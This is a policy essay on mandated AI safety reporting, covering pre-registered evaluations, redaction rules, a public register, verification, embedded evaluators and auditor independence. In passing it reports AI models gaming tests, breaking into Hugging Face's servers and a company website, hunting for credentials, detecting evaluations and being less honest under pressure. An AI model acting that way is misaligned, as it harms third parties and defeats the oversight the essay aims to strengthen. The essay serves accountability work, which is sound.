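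Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, has a similar list of corrections, including one to a wrong setting in the description of a result. Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states which of the two each section tested.

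Both companies publish unwelcome results as well. OpenAI included the UK institute's finding about simulated attacks, and reported that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models.

A change log that starts on the day of publication cannot show earlier changes. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between models and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are sensible, but Anthropic could have known both before the run. A registered plan would show whether it would have discounted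 a low score for the same reasons.

A mandate would have to require developers to register their interpretation in advance, because STREAM's criterion on registration only requires them to state whether they did. A developer can meet that criterion by answering no, which is appropriate for a standard used only to grade the quality of reporting.

### Tests that change quickly

An obvious objection to fixed plans is that AI moves too fast for them. A developer may find a better test a week before release, or learn from an accident that it needs a new one. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company built a test of whether a model would cheat by attacking nearby systems when given the chance. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. It would be foolish to forbid such a test just because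 nobody had planned it in January.

A developer can register a new test on the day it finishes building it, before the first scored run, and that should take less than an hour if the form is short. The developer can also change an existing plan as often as it likes, as long as it logs each change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how test rules affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments to its registered plan. The researchers also kept every negative result, and stopped and reworked four faulty runs.

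Few readers will go through a log of 147 amendments to find the three that matter, so the form could put changes to the main outcome, the settings and the decision rule at the top and leave the rest in an appendix. If a developer replaces the main test late, it should normally run both versions and report both scores, unless the old test is so faulty that its score means nothing, like the one Larkfield abandoned.

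### Models that recognize tests

A more serious objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports one case in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking.

Models now recognize tests often enough to undermine some results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 51% of samples. Partly because the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in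 Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment because a model so often said it was being tested.

It is less clear how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, although that model recognized tests much more often than earlier models did.

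The effect could also make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or it may attack a system because it correctly concludes that the system is fake. The UK institute could not tell whether the second possibility explained Astra's simulated attacks. It pointed out that other models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions in real incidents.

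Registration can stop a developer from selectively dismissing results because the model recognized the test, though it cannot prevent the recognition itself. Without a rule set in advance, a company could throw out an alarming result on those grounds and keep a reassuring one with the same rate of recognition. The entry should state how the developer will measure recognition and how much of it would invalidate a reassuring score.

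OpenAI published a useful check in which it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra also voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model voiced suspicion, Astra received about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

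This makes it unlikely that stated suspicion of being tested explains the result. But the check only catches suspicion that the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model doesn't suspect a test. Developers can supplement these tests with measurements of a model's internal activity and with records of real use, where there is no test to recognize.

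### Details that could help attackers

A full account of a biological weapons test might teach readers about biological weapons. The tasks are the most dangerous part, followed by the model's best answers and the methods that got around its safeguards. Most fields in a registry entry carry little of this risk. Larkfield's attempts, time limits and decision rule, for example, would not help anyone break into a network.

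McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer would then publish that body's statement about what it saw. The researchers also show how to publish a sample question with the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure blacked out, so that readers can still judge how hard the question is.

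Secrecy also protects the test. If a developer publishes its tasks, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then memorize the answers or recognize the test. Even a public description of a test's design might make it easier to recognize. Until the model's release, the regulator could keep the entry sealed and publish only its number and date. Readers would then know that a plan existed before the results, and could read it once the results were out.

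## Deciding what may be withheld and how reports are published

Legislators also have to decide who can read each item in these reports, and when. An item can be published immediately, after a delay, or only as part of a total, or it can be given only to the regulator.

### A test for each item

To choose between these options, legislators can ask who needs the item, what harm publishing it would do and whether that harm fades with time. An item should be published at once if that would do no real harm, and after a fixed delay if the harm would fade. If the harm would last, publishing only a total may still give readers most of what they need, provided the total hides the sensitive detail. Everything else should go only to the regulator.

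Suppose an AI agent gets into a company's server through a flaw in common software. Publishing the flaw the next day would help other attackers. Once the software's maker has fixed it and customers have installed the fix, publishing it would do little harm, and other developers could learn from the case. But instructions for growing a dangerous virus could be as useful to an attacker in ten years as they are now.

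Embarrassment should not count as harm. If a developer loses customers because its safety record is bad, the mandate is working as intended.

The table applies the test to some items from the three AI reports.

| Item | Who needs it, besides the regulator | Harm from publication | Does the harm fade? | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute of a released model** | Researchers | Slight help to rivals | Yes | Public at release |
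| **Computing set aside for a future model** | Few people | Reveals the developer's plans | Yes | Regulator until release |
| **Plan for an evaluation** | Researchers and customers | May help the model recognize the test | Mostly, once the test is over | Public at the model's release |
| **Tasks in a weapons test** | A few outside experts | Helps attackers and spoils the test | No | Regulator and experts it approves |
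| **Serious incident: what happened and to whom** | Customers, insurers and victims | Mostly embarrassment | Not relevant | Public once the immediate danger is over |
| **Serious incident: the flaw the agent used** | Other developers and owners of similar systems | Helps attackers | Yes, after a fix | Public 90 days after the fix |
| **Near misses** | Researchers | May discourage candid reports | Partly | Public totals for each kind; details to the regulator |

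### Deferral in the EU tax directive

*Directive (EU) 2021/2101* (2021), the law behind the Romanian tax reports, allows member states to let companies delay publishing figures if disclosure would seriously damage their commercial position. A company that does this must note the omission in its report, give its reasons and publish the figures within five years. It can never delay figures for places on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

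Companies used the clause in 21 of the 164 Romanian reports, or 13%. Aliprandi and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 withheld figures for particular countries. Colgate-Palmolive left out only its revenue, arguing that many of its direct competitors were privately held or absent from Romania and so did not have to report. International Distribution Services, a British logistics group, withheld its figures for every country, although the directive allows companies to postpone only "specific items of information".

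The directive does not require an official to approve what companies withhold, so each company judges its own case. Aliprandi and colleagues suggest that the EU could require approval, set a minimum standard for "serious prejudice" or shorten the permitted delay. Some companies withheld information because they had to publish before rivals in other member states. That reason will disappear as the directive takes effect across the EU, and companies promised full disclosure at that point in 11 of the 21 reports. Others cited commercial sensitivity in general, a reason they could give every year.

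Nobody can yet tell whether companies will publish what they postponed. The first Romanian reports were due at the end of 2024, so some of the missing figures may not appear until the end of 2029. The European Commission must finish its review of the clause by June 2027.

A five-year delay would be far too long for most AI reports. If the largest training runs keep growing four- or five-fold a year, they will be more than a thousand times larger by then, and few readers will care about the old models. A delay of six months, or until the developer releases its next model, would protect most commercial plans, and the information would still be useful when published.

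The ban on postponing publication of figures for listed jurisdictions is worth copying, even though the list is a poor guide to where companies book untaxed profits. An AI law could name facts that no developer may postpone publishing, such as whether a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds or whether an incident harmed someone outside the company.

### Trade secrets in the Toxics Release Inventory

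A plant that reports to the Toxics Release Inventory can keep only the identity of a chemical secret. It must still publish the pounds released and a general name for the type of chemical. The EPA receives both the full and public versions of the report, and describes the chemical's health effects without revealing its identity. A company cannot claim a trade secret in the emergency notice it must give when a dangerous chemical escapes (EPA, 2022).

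A company that claims a trade secret has to justify the claim when it files. EPA's *EPCRA Trade Secret Forms and Instructions* sets out a form with six questions, and the company must certify its answers. The agency estimates that a claim takes 9.5 hours on average.

Few companies make trade secret claims in the Toxics Release Inventory. EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)* lists six claims for 2018, six for 2019 and 13 for 2020. Nearly 21,000 facilities now report to the inventory, according to EPA.

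Companies have claimed secrecy far more often under the Toxic Substances Control Act, another American chemicals law. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarizes a 1992 report that the EPA commissioned on secrecy under that act. Companies claimed confidentiality for at least half of the information they submitted under it. In 1988 they made 23 trade secret claims in more than 70,000 Toxics Release Inventory forms, or 0.03%.

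Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, reports that the inventory's rules differed from the other law's in five ways. Companies had to justify secrecy claims at the start, a senior official had to certify them, and false claims carried civil and criminal penalties. Companies could withhold very little, and the public version had to show exactly what was missing. Under the other law, a company could often claim secrecy by ticking a box.

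The rules probably do not explain the whole difference, because a newly invented chemical is more likely to be a valuable secret than a common solvent on a public list. But many of the claims under the other law were weak. Between 1979 and 1982, when companies had to justify their claims upfront, about 70% of notices for new chemicals kept the chemical's identity secret. The EPA then dropped that requirement, and the share reached 92% by 1990. When the agency challenged a group of claims about health and safety data in 1990, companies withdrew or narrowed every one. One company had hidden its name and the chemical's to avoid alarming people about a "highly unusual" health effect found in a study. Congress tightened the law in 2016, and most claims now expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

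Outside checks do little to explain why the inventory has so few claims. Members of the public can ask the EPA to review a claim, but they have done so only twice, in 1989 and 1990. The agency did no in-depth reviews of its own in the three years before its latest count. Companies seem to make few claims because each one takes work and covers only one fact.

Trade secret claims have recently risen under the wider 1986 act, which also makes companies list the hazardous chemicals they store. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) summarizes a notice in which the EPA raises its estimate of the paperwork from about 2,700 hours a year to 7,021 because of extra claims in 2023 and 2024. If each claim still takes 9.5 hours, that is about 740 claims a year, up from 283. The EPA estimates that only 55 facilities make them. Almost all the earlier claims concerned stored chemicals,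 so the rise does not necessarily mean that companies are withholding more from the inventory.

### Certificates that delay trial results

The sponsor of a clinical trial usually has a year to submit results. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, the sponsor can get more time by certifying that the trial tested a product regulators had not yet approved, and that it is seeking approval or may seek it later. Sponsors can submit a similar certificate for new uses of approved products.

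The delay ends 30 days after the earliest of several events, such as approval of the product. If none happens, NLM limits the delay to two years after the sponsor filed the certificate. The registry shows when a sponsor first filed a certificate, so researchers can count these trials and exclude them when calculating how many results are overdue.

This arrangement suits information that stops being sensitive after a particular event. Once their products are on sale, a drug company has less reason to hide its results and an AI developer has less reason to hide an evaluation plan. The two-year limit matters because the event may never happen. Without the limit, a developer that promised to publish an evaluation "at release" could keep the results secret forever by using the model only inside the company.

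### What the AI laws let developers withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The developer must describe what it has removed and keep the full text for five years.

These rules are looser than the inventory's. A developer can redact any part of a document on these grounds, not just one kind of fact. The law sets no date for publishing the redacted text and doesn't require the developer to send the state an unredacted copy. If nobody asks for the full text within five years, the developer can delete it without anyone having checked the redaction.

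A stronger rule would have developers file the full and redacted versions with the regulator on the same day. For each redaction, a senior official at the company would state the legal ground, the kind of information removed, the harm publication would do and the date when that harm should end. Instead of just "Removed for security reasons", the explanation would have to tell readers what is missing and when to look again, as in "Removed the method that got around the model's safeguards, until we have fixed it or for 12 months at most".

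Incident reports are even more secret, because California exempts them from its public records law, so journalists cannot get them with a records request. The exemption also covers reports from employees, according to CounselStack. New York's incident reports also go to the state, not the public.

California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list doesn't include other developers, so if one company's agent finds a new way out of a testing environment, its rivals may not hear about it until their own agents do the same. The state could send those rivals a short technical warning without naming the company involved.

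### Anonymous summaries from a handful of companies

California's anonymized yearly summary of incidents, which begins in 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity works well when thousands of companies report, but only a few train models above California's threshold. Suppose the summary lists three incidents, including one in which an agent injured a hospital patient. If newspapers covered the injury, readers will know which developer was involved. If only two developers had incidents, each can subtract its own from the total to find how many the other had.

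Totals can also reveal confidential business figures. Suppose the state publishes total agent-hours so that readers can calculate an incident rate. The total is 100 million hours, of which Developer A accounts for 70 million, Developer B for 25 million and three smaller companies for the rest. B can subtract its own hours and conclude that A's agents ran for at most 75 million, about 7% above the true figure.

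To protect individual companies' figures, statistical agencies often suppress a total if fewer than three companies contribute to it or if one company dominates it. They may have to suppress other figures too, so that nobody can work out the missing one by subtraction. With five developers and four kinds of incident, most of the table could be blank. Combining reports from California, New York and Illinois would not help much, since largely the same companies will report to all three.

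The first summary could show few incidents or none, even after a year of well-known breakouts, because California decided that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet its definition of an incident. Readers who do not know the definition might find the low count reassuring.

For serious incidents, a better approach is to name the developer but publish less detail. American regulators already name the carmaker in crash reports and the manufacturer in reports on medical devices. A public entry for an AI incident could give the developer, the model, the date, the kind of event, the harm and whether the developer has fixed the cause. The engineers' account of what went wrong would stay in the confidential report. Some developers may still report less candidly if they are named publicly, but the details most useful to a plaintiff would remain private.

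### Scattered files and searchable databases

Public reports can still be very hard to use. Aliprandi and colleagues had to gather the Romanian tax reports from company websites. Some companies had published scanned letters, which the researchers had to convert into text. SGS, a Swiss testing company, disclosed in a footnote at the end of its report that its parent had not supplied the group's figures.

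Romania let companies use any layout that contained the required information, and nobody seems to have checked the entries. Booking Holdings' report gives Austria the country code AU, which is Australia's, and gives Cyprus the code "No". A person would spot these mistakes, but a computer sorting thousands of reports by code would record the Austrian profits as Australian.

Even counting the reports was difficult. The Fair Tax Foundation, a British organisation that certifies companies' tax conduct, had found 152 Romanian filings by October 2025, while Aliprandi and colleagues later counted 164. The two teams classified some reports differently and stopped collecting at different times. The foundation's *Research reveals that multinationals are divided on tax transparency* notes that Romania's business register was not yet working as a public source for the reports.

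The EU has since fixed part of the problem by requiring companies to use a common, machine-readable template for financial years starting in 2025 or later. But companies still publish their reports on their own websites or in national registers, and the directive requires a report to stay online for only five years. The EU plans to open a single site for company disclosures in July 2027, though these tax reports are not yet among the documents it will hold. Australia's tax office, by contrast, collects the reports and publishes them itself.

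ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Researchers can download the records and check thousands of trials for missing results. They can use the toxic release data in much the same way, through one database that covers more than 760 chemicals.

AI reporting currently looks more like Romania's system. SB 53 requires each developer to publish its framework on its own website. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's portal, which only accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. There are so few developers that their documents are easy to find for now, but it is harder to tell which version applied on a given date, or whether a score refers to the model customers are using.

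### A register for AI reports

A usable register would put every public report on one government site and hold the confidential versions in the same system. California, New York and Illinois could share the register so that a developer files only once.

Models need fixed identifiers because a product name can stay the same when the model changes. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the sample evaluation entry, sells "Larkfield 3" for a year and retrains it twice without renaming it. A test from March may then be a poor guide to the model that customers use in December. If each released set of weights has its own number, such as 0031, 0032 and 0033, the register can show which one was on sale on any date. Every compute figure, test and incident report would include the number of the model it covers.

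| Feature | Rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **One site** | A filing counts only when it is in the register | Readers searching company websites |
| **Machine-readable files** | Standard fields that anyone can download in bulk, with a readable page for each report | Researchers copying figures from PDFs |
| **Checks on entry** | The form rejects unknown codes, missing units and impossible dates | Austria appearing as Australia |
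| **Fixed identifiers** | Permanent numbers for each developer, model, test and incident | Old test results passing for new ones |
| **Dated versions** | Corrections add a new version, and old ones stay online permanently | Silent changes and vanished reports |
| **Marked gaps** | Each empty field says "zero", "not applicable", "not measured" or "withheld" | Readers mistaking a secret for a zero |
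| **Automatic release** | Withheld items carry a publication date, and the site publishes them on that date unless the regulator approves an extension | Delays that never end |

Automatic release works only because the regulator already has the full text. Under the EU directive, a company that postponed its figures in 2024 must publish them itself years later, and somebody has to notice if it does not. In the register, Larkfield would have to apply for more time before the release date, and readers would see both the request and the decision.

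The register should also make it possible to detect changes to evaluation plans that stay sealed until release. When Larkfield files a plan, the site could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the file. The code does not reveal the plan, but changing even one word would produce a different code. When the plan becomes public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that neither Larkfield nor the regulator has altered the text.

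## Checking whether reports are true

A register can reject an impossible date, but it will accept a false figure that is plausible. Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. An engineer could report 9 × 10^25, which is below it, either deliberately or by mistakenly entering the chips' utilization as 30% instead of 40%. Larkfield could also mislead readers with a true figure. It could announce that its model failed 97% of hacking tests without mentioning that the model got only one attempt at each.

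These faults need different checks. Recalculating the training compute total from the model's parameters and training tokens would expose the mistake. A dishonest engineer could change those numbers too, so catching a lie usually takes records that the company does not control. The hacking test figure would pass both checks, and only someone who knows how such tests work would think to ask about the number of attempts.

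In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, problems that checking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

### Air monitors and first digits

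Regulators can sometimes measure what a company reports without entering its premises. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air releases that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

Comparing plants' reported releases with air monitor readings cannot identify which plants misreported. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to have to report, and the wind may carry a plant's releases away from the monitor. A mismatch also doesn't prove that anyone lied, since a plant can lower its reported figure by reclassifying releases or changing how it estimates them.

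De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the figures. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. A plant whose releases grow by 10% a year illustrates why. Its releases take more than seven years to rise from 100 pounds to 200, and during that time the first digit is 1. They take just over one year to rise from 900 pounds to 1,000, while the first digit is 9.

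If 1,000 plants report their releases, about 79 of the figures should begin with 5, though the count would usually vary by chance between 62 and 96. If 150 begin with 5, many plants may have guessed a round number, such as 500 or 5,000 pounds.

Honest figures do not always follow Benford's law, so de Marchi and Hamilton used the monitors as a reference. If the first digits of the measured concentrations became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the reported releases to show the same pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later used the law to study lead reports over time and found that accuracy had improved, a result they describe as a puzzle.

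The digit test is better at detecting invented numbers than consistent understatement. If every plant reported exactly half of its true releases, the figures would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount does not change the pattern.

Checking first digits against Benford's law would be almost useless for the figures that AI developers report, because there are too few of them and they cover too narrow a range. The law predicts that about three of ten compute figures will begin with 1, but anything from one to six would be unremarkable. If most new frontier models take between 2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations, none of those models' totals will begin with 1, even if they are all honest. An auditor inside a company could try the test on thousands of records of individual computing jobs, but the public will never have that many numbers.

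### Matching reports with other records

Tax authorities rely heavily on a simpler check, which is to compare a person's tax return with what others report about the same income. Employers report the wages they pay, and banks report the interest. For 2014 to 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service estimated that taxpayers misreported about 1% of income such as wages, where employers also withhold the tax. The rate was 6% for income that others report without withholding much tax, and 55% for income that nobody else reports. People whose income nobody else reports may differ in other ways, but the gap between 6% and 55% suggests that a second record greatly reduces misreporting.

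AI developers have suppliers, customers and testing partners who could provide such records. The law would have to require those companies to keep the records under the same model and incident numbers that the developer uses, so that a regulator can match them to the developer's reports.

**Compute.** The run in the earlier example performed 7.2 × 10^25 operations and used 50 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run should have used about 70 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. A cloud provider's invoice or the data centre's power meter can confirm this without revealing anything about the model. If the meter shows twice as much, the developer has to account for the rest, perhaps with records showing that other chips were serving customers.

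Energy records are too imprecise to settle a close case. The same 50 million chip-hours would produce 10^26 operations if the chips ran at 56% of their peak speed, but only about 7 × 10^25 at 40%, and the electricity bill might look much the same. To tell the difference, an inspector would need the training logs, or the number of parameters and training tokens.

A regulator can look for unreported incidents by comparing developers' reports with those from owners of breached servers, cloud providers and the platforms that agents use, all of which have their own logs. A developer's own logs are also useful, even for events it missed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for test runs in which models had reached the open internet. The search found four cases, including one in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked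 a real company's website across four separate runs. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so that partner's records would have been an obvious place to check.

An auditor can check a developer's classifications by reading a random sample instead of 481 million transcripts. Suppose a developer has classed 10,000 events as minor, but 2% of them were serious. A random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one serious event. The auditor, rather than the developer, has to draw the sample. Sampling cannot find events that the developer never logged, but staged incidents can test for those gaps. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

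**Evaluations.** Another laboratory can check a reported result by repeating the test. In the sample registry entry, Larkfield's model broke into 14 of 200 simulated networks. If a laboratory tries 200 fresh networks and the model breaks into 24, luck could explain the difference. If it breaks into 40, luck is very unlikely to be the reason, and the laboratory should compare its prompts, tools and model version with Larkfield's.

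Repeating a test is difficult. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in a talk that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. A laboratory also needs the software the developer used around the model. Few developers will send their weights to an outside laboratory, so the people repeating the test may have to work inside the company.

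### Inspectors and resident evaluators

Officials already make this kind of visit under the older mandates. Food and Drug Administration inspectors go to hospitals that run clinical trials and compare the data a sponsor submitted with the patients' records. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. But most current inspection at AI companies is voluntary.

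Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should work inside the company. They used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only the model also cannot judge whether the company's monitors cover all its uses, or how staff respond to a warning.

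Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like" access. EconoTimes reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

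OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
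|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
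| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

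### When the company can edit the findings

Companies have a good reason to review these reports before publication, since an evaluator may have found a way past the safeguards or learned how a rival could train a better model. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A law could allow this delay but limit it, for example to 90 days after a fix, as suggested above for flaws that agents exploit, with a final deadline in case the company never fixes the problem.

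Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion but little evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

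Anthropic did not use this power to suppress every unwelcome finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that outsiders with access to its data disagreed with the company about the threshold.

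OpenAI's assessors have some protection too. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A mandate should require that the regulator receive them too, as with developers' own redacted documents.

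Access will not help much if the developer has made no claim precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. For now, auditors can confirm that a developer ran its registered test and followed its decision rule. They will often have to use judgment to decide whether the test was a good guide to danger, and they should report that judgment separately from the facts they confirmed.

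### Staff who report problems

Staff who know a report is false also need protection to speak up. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief directors on these disclosures every quarter.

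The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably does not protect an accountant who notices that the electricity bill does not match the compute report, or a contractor who grades test results. It also does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that gap matters. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* covered the departure of three safety researchers at the start of October. On 9 October the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also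 said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

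Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or which rule the researchers broke, so outsiders cannot tell. Other employees cannot tell either, and if they don't know what they are allowed to share, the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

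A law could require each developer to agree in writing with its evaluators on what staff may tell them, and protect any employee who stays within those terms. If the company then dismisses someone who has spoken to an evaluator, it should have to show a labour official exactly how that person broke the terms. It could do this confidentially, so that real secrets would stay protected while someone outside the company checked its claim.

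### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a government agency and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

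Some conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others proposes how California should verify companies' claims. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the state office that receives incident reports. A rule against any past connection could leave no qualified evaluators. It would be more practical to require evaluators to disclose their ties and to wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed.

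Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are easier to regulate than friendships. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR announced in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to stop working with any one company. Transluce is accepting no payment for its work at OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and office space.

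OpenAI has offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that payment never depends on the results. An assessor that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Extracts from the contracts OpenAI was using at the time show that assessors also needed its written approval before publishing anything. Commercial ties can also go beyond fees. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

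The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment on this system. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit even though the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in pay alone.

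American plans for AI audits mostly let the developer choose its auditor. The companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Reuters reported in December that they had until the end of the month to hire them. Two California bills tried to regulate the auditors. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency that published their details and took complaints. That would help a regulator find a bad auditor, but a developer could still hire the most lenient one enrolled.

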